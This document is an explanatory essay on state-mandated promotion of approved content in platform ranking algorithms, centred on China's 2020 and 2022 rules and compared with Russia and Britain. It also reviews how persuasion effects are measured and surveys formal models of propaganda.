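# Using ranking algorithms to instill state-endorsed values, and the evidence on its effects

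## How ranking could change what people believe

Social media feeds, video apps and search engines hold far more material than anyone could look at, so the companies that run them use software called ranking algorithms to decide which items each user sees and in what order. Most companies choose an order that keeps people watching and clicking. Some governments, most notably China's, have added their own aims. China requires platforms to give better placement to content that fits the Communist Party's outlook and mood, which official rules call "mainstream values" and "positive energy". This is an example of mandated promotion, a state requirement that a platform show approved content more often or more prominently.

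Governments that set such rules hope users will adopt the approved values. Showing people the content is different from changing their minds, but people often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

### How a feed gets its order

Large platforms rank content in much the same way, and they have made a good deal of the method public. A plain account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. X (2026), the company formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed that follows the same pattern:

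1. **Candidates.** The software cuts the vast stock of available posts down to a manageable number, typically a few hundred. X takes some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere, matched to the user's past activity. It then discards duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked.
2. **Predictions.** For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. X's model predicts fifteen such actions.
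3. **Score.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and shares have positive weights. Blocks and reports have negative ones.
4. **Adjustments.** The software lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise fill the feed, sorts what remains and removes posts that break the platform's rules.

Companies choose the weights. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply apparently counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from CSMaP at New York University. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has published a similar formula, which multiplies the predicted probability of an action by that action's "value weight" to get a priority score, as reported in China's Next Wave's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). Douyin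 says that people oversee the system alongside the model.

Staff can also bypass the ranking score. TikTok employees had a "heating" tool that pushed a chosen video into feeds until it reached a target number of views. Heated videos made up around 1–2% of daily views, according to an internal document that Forbes obtained and Deseret News described in *TikTok employees can control what goes viral through heating button*. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Staff Can Decide What Goes Viral* reports that TikTok confirmed some employees could heat videos and said they did so to introduce celebrities and new creators.

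### Where a mandate can enter

The simplest way to favour approved content is to boost its score. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a like has a weight of 1, a share 5 and a report −20. A comedy clip with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a share and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. A state broadcaster's clip with chances of 4%, 1% and 0.1% scores 0.07. If the platform triples the broadcaster's score to 0.21, its clip moves ahead. Twitter sold a similar boost in 2023, when a paid subscription could double or quadruple the score of a user's posts. A boosted clip still has to compete with others, so one that scores only 0.01 stays near the bottom even after tripling.

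A reserved slot puts the approved item at the top of the page, or in every tenth position, whatever its score. With a curated list, editors choose the items for a "trending" panel or a front page, leaving little or nothing for the algorithm to rank. The remaining option is to demote rival content, which moves approved content up.

Where posts spread by resharing, a small demotion can barely change a post's reach or greatly reduce it. In a simulation that the Knight First Amendment Institute describes, cutting the chance that a user sees a post by 10% hardly changed its reach, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on the simulated network.

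Platforms do not always get the result they intend. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed ranking to favour friends and family over media and brands, but posts expressing outrage and division gained reach instead. So a rule requiring platforms to promote certain content does not by itself show that the content was amplified. Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets from ranking compared with a stated baseline, such as a feed in order of posting time, and it has to be measured.

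### From placement to behaviour

Five things have to happen for promotion to do all that a government might hope. The approved item must get a better position (placement). Users must notice it and take it in (attention). They must come to agree with it (belief), still agree some weeks or months later (persistence), and act differently as a result (behaviour).

*The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, an article about an American health campaign, explains that the psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a series of steps, with part of the audience dropping out at each one. If, for example, promotion puts an item in front of 60% of users, 40% of those take it in, 10% of those come to agree, 50% of those still agree a month later, and 20% of those act on it, then about 0.24% of all users end up behaving differently. Douyin has more than 600 million daily users, according to Feng's *ByteDance-owned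 Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, so 0.24% would be over 1.4 million people.

There is decent evidence that ranking an item higher draws more attention to it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed. They rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so different people saw the same post at different heights. Participants picked the posts they wanted to read more of. A post's odds of being picked were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the feed than in first place. Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices.

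Yet a post's position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people found it. This suggests that clicks shouldn't be read as agreement, but the evidence is limited. Participants rated the posts themselves, not the subjects they dealt with, and spent a few minutes with a mix of Reddit content, mostly pictures and videos. Even if a higher position doesn't make a post seem more trustworthy, someone could still absorb its message over months of seeing similar posts.

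Many laboratory studies test whether a message persuades people but not whether they would choose to read it, because the researcher hands it to them and asks them to read it. This is called forced exposure. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, points out that participants in such studies often pay attention because of the research setting, not the material. Phone users can swipe a message away, so their exposure is selective. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. A forced-exposure study may therefore show that propaganda persuades people who read it through, but not how many people would.

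The last step, from awareness to behaviour, is no more certain. *From awareness to behaviour* (Kite, Gale and colleagues, 2018) examined Make Healthy Normal, an Australian campaign against obesity. The campaign's first phase taught people more about exercise guidelines and the health effects of excess weight but did not change their behaviour. Just after the peak of the television advertising, only 35% of those surveyed recognised the campaign when shown its advertisements.

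Kite and colleagues found that most steps in their chain went together with the next, but these were survey correlations, and some links skipped intermediate steps. Marketing scholars still argue about whether such chains are worth keeping. Weilbacher wants to abandon them as conceptually weak, while Barry replies that they are merely hard to test. The chain is useful mainly as a checklist for judging mandated promotion. People do not always go through the steps in order, and some may repeat a slogan because colleagues do, without changing their beliefs.

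### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a platform spends a month promoting videos that praise a government campaign against corruption. A viewer might come to think that corruption matters more than housing or wages. Communication researchers call this agenda setting, and it requires no change in her opinion of the campaign. She might come to believe that the campaign is working. She might privately doubt it but conclude that most other people believe it. Such a belief about what others believe is called a second-order belief. Or she might learn only which answers are safe to give in a survey.

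A government may be content with any of these outcomes. A citizen who thinks everyone else is satisfied has less reason to complain publicly, whatever he thinks himself. But only the second outcome is persuasion in the ordinary sense, and researchers can confuse it with the others if their survey has only one question about "support".

Researchers can separate people's own views from their guesses about other people's views by asking about both. In an experiment on American users' feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) measured support for partisan violence separately from perceptions of that support, and found no effect on either.

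It is harder to separate what people believe from what they are willing to say. Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold because one's real view seems unsafe or unwelcome. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term, was interested in how it lets an unpopular government look popular, even to its own citizens.

An experiment can still measure the effect of promoted content when people falsify their answers, as long as those who saw the content and those who did not falsify them by the same amount. But promotion also gives people a clue to the official line, which may change how much they falsify their answers. A rise in stated support could then reflect caution rather than a change in belief.

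One way around this is the list experiment, which hides a sensitive answer inside a count. Researchers give a random half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% of the second group must agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed a personal answer. If 85% say yes when an interviewer asks them directly, the 25-point difference is an estimate of falsification.

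A list experiment estimates how many people in a group agree with a sensitive statement, but not which ones. Anyone who agrees with all five statements, however, reveals this by answering "five". The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others. Its estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error of around 9 percentage points for 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of counts, compared with about 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. A list experiment can therefore detect a large gap between private and public opinion, but it will usually miss the small shifts that a change in ranking might produce.

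### How researchers measure an effect

An audit records what a system outputs. For example, researchers might open test accounts, scroll, and count how many items come from state media. This is the right way to establish placement and amplification, but it does not measure what users believe. Comparing people who watch a lot of state content with people who watch little does not show whether the content changed their beliefs, since those who already like the government may seek it out. An experiment randomly assigns people to see different things, so any later difference between large groups should come from the assignment.

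People assigned to a treatment don't always receive it. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of field evidence, describes an advertising experiment on Yahoo in which only 64% of the treatment group saw the advertisements. It also describes a voter drive in New Haven, Connecticut, in which canvassers spoke to only 27% of the households on their list. Turnout was 47.2% among voters on the list and 44.8% among the rest. This difference of 2.4 points is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Dividing it by 0.27 gives an effect of about 9 points for the people the canvassers reached, assuming the drive had no effect on those they missed.

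The intent-to-treat figure is usually the best one for judging a ranking policy, because a government that dictates where content appears still can't make people look at it.

Studies on real platforms do not always give a clean estimate of that figure. Stray and colleagues altered feeds through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, they analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups, but their result describes only people willing to keep the software.

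Different surveys use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. Stray and colleagues reduced an index of hostility between American parties by 0.027 SD, which moves that person to about the 51st. The effect looks larger when compared with the long-term trend. One component of the index, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the change undid roughly two and a half years of growth.

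The persuasion rate answers a more direct question: of the people who received a message and did not already agree with it, what share did it bring round? DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula, here written as a proportion:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group and C the control group. In each group, y is the share holding the view (or taking the action) and e is the share exposed to the message. The last term, y0, is the share who would hold the view with no message.

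Suppose 43% of the treatment group support a policy, compared with 40% of the control group. Suppose also that 60% of the treatment group saw the promoted content, compared with 10% of the control group, who came across it by chance. Dividing the difference in support (0.03) by the difference in exposure (0.50) gives 0.06. If about 40% would have supported the policy anyway, 60% were left to persuade, and dividing 0.06 by 0.60 gives a persuasion rate of about 10%.

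Researchers usually cannot observe y0, so they tend to use the control group's figure instead. This is safe when few people in the control group saw the message or when the effect is small. Here the correction makes little difference, giving a y0 of 39.4% and a rate of 9.9%.

The persuasion rate can be high even when a message has little overall effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. The formula also assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone it could persuade. A later statistical paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate. The persuasion rate is therefore best read alongside the simple difference between the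 groups, which was three points in the worked example.

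## What governments require platforms to promote

At the start of 2018 Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, had about 360 million monthly users. Many of them followed the news through its "hot search" list, a ranking of popular searches. On 27 January the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, ordered the company to suspend that list and several others for a week. The regulator accused Weibo of promoting users' posts containing pornography and ethnic discrimination, as Luo (2018) reported in *Sina Weibo closes 'hot' lists after rebuke*.

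Even before the regulator stepped in, the list did not reliably reflect public interest, because companies and celebrities were paying agencies to move their names higher. The day after the order, Weibo banned 38 popular search terms that it suspected someone had paid to promote, according to The China Project's *Sina Weibo denounced for manipulation of trending topics and inadequate censorship* (2018).

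Weibo's lists came back a week later with a new curated section called "New Era", after Xi Jinping's slogan for his own period of rule. It carried searches about government policies and national achievements, according to Caixin Global's *Weibo Raises Patriotic Flag After Crackdown* (2018). The main list now had a reserved slot above the top-ranked item. On the Monday morning, the slot held a state-media article about rural revitalisation, according to South China Morning Post's *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke*. One user complained that the news that made people laugh had gone. Weibo also assigned its own staff to monitor the rankings, according to CGTN's *Sina Weibo re-introduces suspended portals after revamp*.

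In Luo's account, the order required Weibo to inspect itself and make improvements but did not mention a patriotic section. However, the news app Jinri Toutiao and the news outlet Phoenix News, which the regulator had punished earlier that month, also added patriotic sections, so Weibo could guess what would please the regulator. Zhu Wei, a communications law scholar quoted by Luo, called the talks with Weibo a temporary fix and expected a lasting legal mechanism soon.

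### From encouragement to duty

In September 2019, the CAC published draft rules that would have required platforms that push personalised content to build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values, and to let staff override those systems, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*. A 2018 commentary in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* had already argued for this on the grounds that every line of code reflects a choice and carries values, so companies could not excuse themselves by calling their technology neutral. The commentary is right that someone has to choose the weights in a ranking formula, but its argument doesn't settle who should choose them.

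The final version, usually called the content-ecology provisions, came into force on 1 March 2020. China Media Project's *Mass Line Content Control* (2020) finds little substantive change from the draft, except that fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious violations were apparently removed.

Article 5 lists the content that the state encourages people to make and share. In Hao's English version, in *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, the list starts with Xi Jinping Thought and the Party's policies. These are followed by economic and social achievements, socialist core values, answers to public concerns that help people reach consensus, and content that raises China's cultural influence abroad. The final item covers anything tasteful and responsible that praises truth, virtue and beauty or promotes unity and stability. A CAC official said that the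 provisions made clear what counts as "positive energy". A clip of a stranger returning a lost wallet would presumably qualify under the final item, so a tally of positive-energy videos can include videos that aren't political propaganda.

Article 11 covers thirteen kinds of prominent position, including news home pages, trending lists, default search terms, app-store recommendations and the words that typing software suggests. Platforms are "encouraged" to present Article 5 content in these positions but "shall not" use them for "adverse" content, which includes misleading headlines, celebrity scandal, sexual innuendo, gore and vulgarity. The Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), makes the same distinction with *guli* (encourage) and *bude* (must not).

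Article 12 makes this less clear. A platform that recommends content by personalised algorithm "shall" use a model that meets the requirements of Article 11, even though half of Article 11 is only encouragement. A company's lawyer could argue that the only requirement in Article 11 is the ban on adverse content. A regulator could reply that a personalised feed must promote approved content, even if a front page chosen by editors need not.

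A second set of rules, the algorithm provisions, removed most of the doubt. The CAC issued them jointly with the authorities for industry, policing and market regulation, and they have been in force since 1 March 2022. They apply to personalised feeds, rankings and search filters, and to the software that assigns jobs to delivery drivers. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates them in full. Article 6 says providers "shall uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Article 11 also requires them to "vigorously present" content that fits mainstream values on front pages and in hot search terms, selected topics, topic lists and pop-up windows. The 2020 rules used the same Chinese phrase for presenting this content, but with "encourage" where the new provisions have "shall".

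Article 11 also requires a mechanism for manual intervention, so a platform cannot leave these positions entirely to its software. Yet Article 14 bans platforms from using algorithms to "over-recommend", manipulate topic lists or control hot searches in ways that influence public opinion or evade supervision. Together, the two articles require a company to adjust its trending list to serve the state but forbid it from doing so for its own purposes.

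The rules also give users some rights. Platforms must publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their algorithms. They must let users delete the tags that describe their interests, and must offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or a way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. A platform can meet this last requirement with a feed that is identical for everyone, which can still carry all the approved content. No article requires platforms to label the items they promote to comply with the rules.

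The opt-out may not matter much. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that tags are a small part of how Douyin chooses videos, and that what people watch and for how long counts at least as much. The likely alternative is to switch personalisation off altogether, and Toner doubts many people would, because the recommendations are what make the app enjoyable.

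Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a number, which the company must display. The process is closer to registration than to licensing, but officials can see from it which company runs which algorithm. Officials can also carry out security assessments, suggest corrections and set a deadline for them.

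### What a platform risks

The duties differ a good deal in how firmly they bind and in what happens to a company that ignores them:

| Duty | Wording | Penalty in the provisions themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Approved content in prominent positions (2020, Art. 11) | Encouraged | None |
| No adverse content in those positions (2020, Art. 11) | Shall not | Official talk, warning and order to correct; suspension of updates in serious cases |
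| Recommendation models that fit the rules (2020, Art. 12) | Shall | The same |
| Mainstream values and positive energy (2022, Arts. 6 and 11) | Shall | No fine of its own; officials apply other laws and rules |
| Opt-out and filing (2022, Arts. 17 and 24) | Shall | Warning and order to correct; in serious cases suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |

Under the 2022 provisions, a company can be fined for failing to offer an opt-out, but not for failing to spread positive energy. For the latter, Article 32 refers officials to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". These presumably include the 2020 provisions, under which officials can respond with talks, warnings and suspensions.

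The 2021 draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan, about $4,600 at the time. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, a DigiChina expert, attributed the cap to a 1996 limit on the fines ministries could impose through their own rules. The final version raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan, which is still trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

Suspending a popular feature costs a company far more. The CAC did this to Weibo again in June 2020, freezing the trending list for a week for "disturbing online order" and spreading illegal information, as Chen (2020) reported in *Trending in China*. In both Weibo cases, the stated offence was showing the wrong material rather than too little approved material. Companies still have a strong reason to promote approved content, because it helps them stay on good terms with a regulator that has this much discretion.

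Neither set of provisions specifies how many approved items a page must carry, exactly where they must appear or how long they must stay up, so on paper each platform decides how much to amplify them. A platform could comply by putting one item a day at the top of its trending list, or by scattering hundreds through personalised feeds.

### What Xi and Zhuang asked for

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on governing the online "ecosystem". According to Xinhua's official account the next day, *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), Xi Jinping called for more guidance of platforms so that they would take on social responsibility and "consciously become spreaders of positive energy".

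A year later the Party journal *Qiushi* published the speech under Xi's title *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地* (2026), roughly "Make the internet an important front for guiding thought, cultivating morals and passing on culture". It is blunter than the 2025 summary. Xi wants platforms to face "constraint" as well as guidance, to regulate their use of algorithms and to guard against the abuse of traffic (the flow of users' attention). He lists tools including licensing, economic rewards and economic penalties. He also repeats a warning, absent from the 2025 account, that a party unable to pass the test of the internet will not pass the test of staying in power.

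Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, followed on 1 December 2026 with an article in the same journal, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026). Zhuang wants officials to keep improving how traffic is allocated, regulate trending lists further and guide platforms to do more to spread positive energy. Zhuang also concedes that some platforms still put traffic before responsibility, nearly five years after promotion became a duty.

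None of this is law. Cowhig (2026), who posted a translation of the article under the title *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, says the journal *Qiushi* exists mainly to explain and spread the leadership's political line. But companies have good reason to read the CAC director's articles closely, because the CAC drafts rules, accepts filings and suspends trending lists.

Other writers in *Qiushi* were more specific about ranking. Yang Dong, a law professor, compares platforms to a spring and a sluice gate because they gather content and decide what flows out. Yang's *促进网络平台健康规范发展* (2026) proposes that review and recommendation systems give more traffic to works of substance and value. *健全网络生态治理长效机制* (2026), a commentary published on 5 December on the journal's website, 求是网, called for building mainstream values into algorithmic recommendation and content distribution so that the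 pursuit of traffic does not hollow out those values.

The regulator has been pressing platforms to give users more control. According to *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a review in the CAC's own magazine, 中国网信, platforms have added "not interested" buttons and a "one-click cocoon-breaking" function for people whose feeds have become too narrow. These tools may well be useful, but they also make feeds less dependent on a user's past choices, which could leave more room for content the user would never have picked.

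### The state's reasons and its critics

Chinese officials give several reasons for managing what people see, many of which would be familiar in other countries. 求是's editorial *持续营造风清气正的网络生态* (2026) mentions online fraud, the publishing of people's private details, elderly people talked into buying worthless products, and children hooked on vulgar videos. Zhuang adds rumours and content that stirs up hostility. Under matching duties in the 2022 provisions, platforms may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, generate fake news, or push potentially harmful content at minors.

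*Qiushi* states the political reason just as openly. It links the online environment to the security of the regime and its ideology, blames online agitation for unrest in the Middle East and North Africa, and describes the contest for the internet as a contest for people's hearts.

The social harms are a reasonable argument for removing or demoting some content, but a much weaker one for putting Xi Jinping Thought on a trending list, since patriotic videos wouldn't obviously help a child who watches too many videos. The main justifications for the duty to promote are the political reason and Xi's argument that the more good content there is online, the harder it is for wrong and harmful content to take hold. Good content could have this effect without persuading anyone, as long as it took up space and attention.

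Zhuang goes further and claims that the online environment influences how people think, but the figures in the article measure exposure and removal rather than belief. The CAC and its partners run more than 100 major online propaganda campaigns a year, and one series, *Zhisheng*, drew over 7.99 billion views across all media. Between 2021 and 2025, the authorities removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. *Qiushi*'s editors cite a survey in which more than 95% of people were satisfied with the campaign to clean up the internet, but they don't say who conducted the survey or how. Some respondents may also have said they were satisfied because it was the safe answer.

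Another argument for intervention is that commercial rankings have already been corrupted. Wu and Wang (2025), in *从公共镜像到算法商品*, argue that trending lists are now bought and sold, which empties mainstream values of content and undermines the Party's control of the media. They want the state to license the lists. Weibo's 38 suspect search terms lend some support to the claim that places are bought and sold. But a ban on selling places would address that problem without reserving any for the state.

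Critics abroad have generally accepted the consumer protections and objected to the rest. An analysis of the 2021 draft in The Diplomat supports the articles on addiction, price discrimination and harm to minors, but calls the duty to promote mainstream values the mark of a "paternalistic and authoritarian state". Creemers also finds the rules paternalistic and notes that they do not apply to algorithms that government bodies use. Creemers considers the draft the regulator's first comprehensive attempt to govern the order in which people see content, as distinct from censoring it or supplying propaganda.

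Milder criticism has also come from inside China. On 1 December 2026 the business news outlet Yicai responded to Xi's article with an editorial, *明晰内容优劣定义，守护网络生态健康* (2026). Yicai praised his aims and asked for a clearly bounded definition of "mainstream values", so that everyone knows what to expect. This complaint is fair, because the rules require companies to promote these values without defining their limits. Yicai also argued for protecting any taste, highbrow or lowbrow, that does not offend public morals.

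### Russia and Britain

Russia has relied more on controlling the supply of news. Federal Law 208-FZ of 2016, which added Article 10.4 to the country's law on information, applies to news aggregators with more than a million users a day. Owners must check the accuracy of socially significant news before distributing it and stop distributing an item when the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, orders them to. But they are not liable for news they reproduce word for word from a state body's website or from a media outlet that the authorities can identify and hold responsible under Russian media law.

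The law makes some sources safe for aggregators to carry and others dangerous, but it does not require aggregators to promote any of them. After it took effect in January 2017, Yandex, which ran the largest aggregator, dropped unregistered outlets from its news results. This exclusion happens when the software gathers candidates, before it scores them, so the ranking formula can still treat the remaining outlets equally. Readers see what looks like an automatic list of the day's top stories, with no sign of which outlets were excluded. In 2022 Yandex sold the service to VK, an internet group controlled by companies linked to the state gas firm Gazprom.

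Britain requires television guides and menus to feature public-service broadcasters prominently, whatever the content of their programmes. Under section 310 of the Communications Act 2003, the regulator Ofcom keeps a code requiring on-screen programme guides to give public-service channels, such as BBC One and ITV, an appropriate degree of prominence. The Media Act 2024 extends this principle to smart televisions and streaming devices, whose menus must make apps such as BBC iPlayer easy to find.

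No official approves individual programmes, and a documentary attacking the government gets the same place in the guide as one praising it. Broadcasters must also present news with due impartiality. The government has some influence over the BBC, since it sets the licence fee and chooses the chair, but that is much weaker control than issuing a list of approved ideas headed by the leader's own. Rival channels lose the best positions but stay on air. Viewers can read the code and see the channel order.

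In China, the Party defines the approved content, and the regulator that wants it promoted also has competing views removed. This makes the effect of promotion hard to isolate. If Chinese users come to share the official view of an event, the videos at the top of the page may have persuaded them, or they may never have seen a different view. British prominence rules avoid this problem because they don't remove competing views. But researchers can use them only to test whether a better position brings a channel more viewers, because the channels don't share a single message that viewers could adopt.

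Democratic governments have so far been wary of applying such rules to algorithms. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions to make Canadian programmes easier to discover, but bars it from requiring a specific algorithm or source code. In July 2025 Ofcom went further and called for public-service programmes to be prominent on YouTube, through legislation if necessary.

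## Models of when promotion persuades

People have little reason to believe praise of the government in their feed if they know it would appear whatever happened. Economists and political scientists have built formal models that show how a slanted source can still persuade sensible people, or how propaganda could help a government without persuading anybody.

### A citizen who knows the feed is slanted

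The usual starting point is the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The person receiving the message is a Bayesian, meaning she starts with some probability that a claim is true and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. She also knows how the sender selects the evidence. The paper's example is a prosecutor who decides which tests to run and must report the results honestly to a judge, but the same numbers work for a news feed.

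Suppose a citizen will back the government if she thinks the chance that it is competent is at least 0.5. She starts at 0.3. If the government is competent, her feed is always favourable. If it is incompetent, her feed is favourable with probability q, and the rest of the time the bad news gets through. After a favourable feed, her belief that the government is competent is:

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q)

The denominator is the total probability of seeing a favourable feed, and the numerator is the part of that probability that comes from the case where the government is competent.

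| q | Chance of a favourable feed | Belief after a favourable feed | Chance that she backs the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 30% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0.68 | 44% |
| 3/7 | 60% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 72% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 (full mandate) | 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

A moderate slant doubles the government's support, even though she knows the feed is slanted. Good news still raises her belief because the feed sometimes shows bad news. Once q passes 3/7, good news appears too often to change her mind, and the support disappears. The slant never raises her average belief. At q = 3/7, her belief ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages 0.3, the same as her starting belief.

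At q = 1 she learns nothing, so a total mandate that everyone knows about cannot persuade a Bayesian that the government is competent. But a citizen who sees the same feed and wrongly thinks that q is 0.1 moves to about 0.81. If a total mandate does have an effect, either people misjudge the slant or the promotion works in some other way.

Misjudging it would be easy in China, where the rules set no quantities and require no labels.

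Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender sets the rule in advance and cannot hide an unfavorable result later. They show that this is the best case for the sender, so their figures are an upper limit on what persuasion can gain. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption by modeling an official source that sometimes follows its announced rule and sometimes releases whatever the leader wants, while the audience cannot tell which. Applied to the example, officials lose the citizen's support if they replace more than three-sevenths of the bad news in an otherwise honest feed, and a government that could commit to its announced rule would do better.

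### Viewers who can look away

The citizen in the example has to look at the feed, but in Gehlbach and Sonin's *Government Control of the Media* (2008), people can ignore the news. People in the model watch it to decide whether to do something that benefits them only if conditions are good, and they all have other uses for their time. More slant means that each viewer hears good news more often, but it also makes the news less useful, so fewer people watch.

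This greatly lowers the government's best slant. With a starting belief of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the paper's formula puts it at zero, compared with 3/7 for a captive citizen. A slant of 3/7 would leave the broadcaster with no audience, because news that only just tips a decision isn't worth the time it takes to watch. If the action returns three times its cost in good conditions, rather than twice, the best slant rises to about 0.21.

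Gehlbach and Sonin had television in mind, where people choose whether to watch the news. People scrolling through short videos don't make that choice, because official clips are mixed in with other videos. Mandated promotion can therefore reach people who would never turn on a state broadcaster, although they can still swipe past the clips.

Bias also costs a private owner advertising revenue, and in the model the government must cover the loss with subsidies. Chinese regulators rely more on threats, but the mandate still conflicts with the platform's commercial interest.

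### Users who don't correct for ranking

Many people do not reason like the Bayesian citizen. Enke reports in *What You See Is All There Is* that a substantial fraction of experimental participants considered only the information in front of them and treated its average as the overall average. In *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, Brundage, Little and You (2024) call this mistake selection neglect and model it simply, with each type of item's share of what people see proportional to its real share multiplied by its chance of being seen.

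Suppose half of all posts about a city government are favourable, and promotion makes those posts three times as likely to appear. Then 75% of the posts that users see are favourable, and a user who doesn't account for the promotion will think that the city gets things right three times out of four. If 90% of the posts were already favourable, the same promotion would raise the figure only to about 96%. This kind of promotion therefore helps a government most when its record is mixed.

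Selection neglect is hard to prove outside a laboratory. Brundage and colleagues point out that a person who grows fonder of a party after reading a biased source may have ignored the bias, or may have allowed for it but underestimated it. Telling readers the true extent of the bias can help those who underestimated it correct their estimate, but might not affect those who don't adjust for selection at all.

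### Promotion as a show of strength

In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed that propaganda can work even on people who find it ridiculous. Filling every screen with dull slogans shows that a government has money, organisation and obedient companies, so citizens may conclude that opposing it would be dangerous. Huang calls such crude, heavy-handed messages hard propaganda, and subtler, sleeker ones soft propaganda. On this theory, the Chinese state's main television news programme can discourage opposition even though citizens often mock it.

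The citizen still reasons as a Bayesian, but she is learning about the state's power. Suppose she thinks a strong state would manage to dominate the trending lists 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. If she starts out thinking the two are equally likely, seeing the lists dominated raises her belief that the state is strong from 50% to 75%, regardless of the items' content.

Promotion works as a signal only if users notice it. Weibo's reserved slot above the top-ranked search is a good signal because everyone can see that somebody placed the item there. A hidden boost to a clip's score signals nothing. A government that wants to intimidate users should let them see its role, but one that wants to persuade them should hide it, so a single design is unlikely to be ideal for both.

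Fear can also make weak persuasion sufficient. Gitmez and Sonin (2023) argue that propaganda and repression reinforce each other, because persuasion has a stronger effect when opponents are punished more harshly. In the worked example, punishment would lower the belief at which it makes sense for her to back the government. If the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the government can raise q from 3/7 to about 0.64 and keep her support. If it drops to 0.3, she complies even under a full mandate, from which she learns nothing.

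Sonin (2025), in *The Reverse Cargo Cult*, proposes that a lie can help a government because everyone knows it is a lie. Sonin's father visited the 1959 American National Exhibition in Moscow, which displayed a "typical" American kitchen. The Soviet appliances on show were supposedly typical too, but many visitors had never seen anything like them. They knew their own government was faking, so they assumed the Americans were as well. In Sonin's model, citizens who catch their leader lying think less of politicians in general, so they disbelieve foreign claims of prosperity and see less point in replacing their leader. The argument depends on people being unable to check independently what life is like abroad.

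### Following other people

Someone can also support a government because everyone else seems to. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little 2017) models citizens who want to support a government that performs well but also want to act like those around them. Propaganda makes the government's record look better than it is. Some citizens believe the inflated record, while the rest know the true one.

Suppose a quarter of the population is credulous, and everyone puts three-quarters of the weight on matching others and one-quarter on the government's real performance. If propaganda inflates the government's record by 10 points, the credulous raise their support by 10. By Little's formula, the informed raise theirs by about 4.3, because they expect the credulous to increase their support and other informed people to follow. Average support rises 5.7 points, although only a quarter of the population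 believes the claim. If the weight on matching others rises to nine-tenths, the informed raise their support by about 6.9 points.

The informed can't lead the credulous towards the truth, because the credulous don't know that there is anything to correct. Little also considers a population in which nobody believes the propaganda but some people wrongly think that others do. Strong pressure to conform then produces much the same behaviour as when some people do believe it.

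In this model, the government tends to produce more propaganda where propaganda is less effective, so a large volume of promotion is poor evidence that promotion works.

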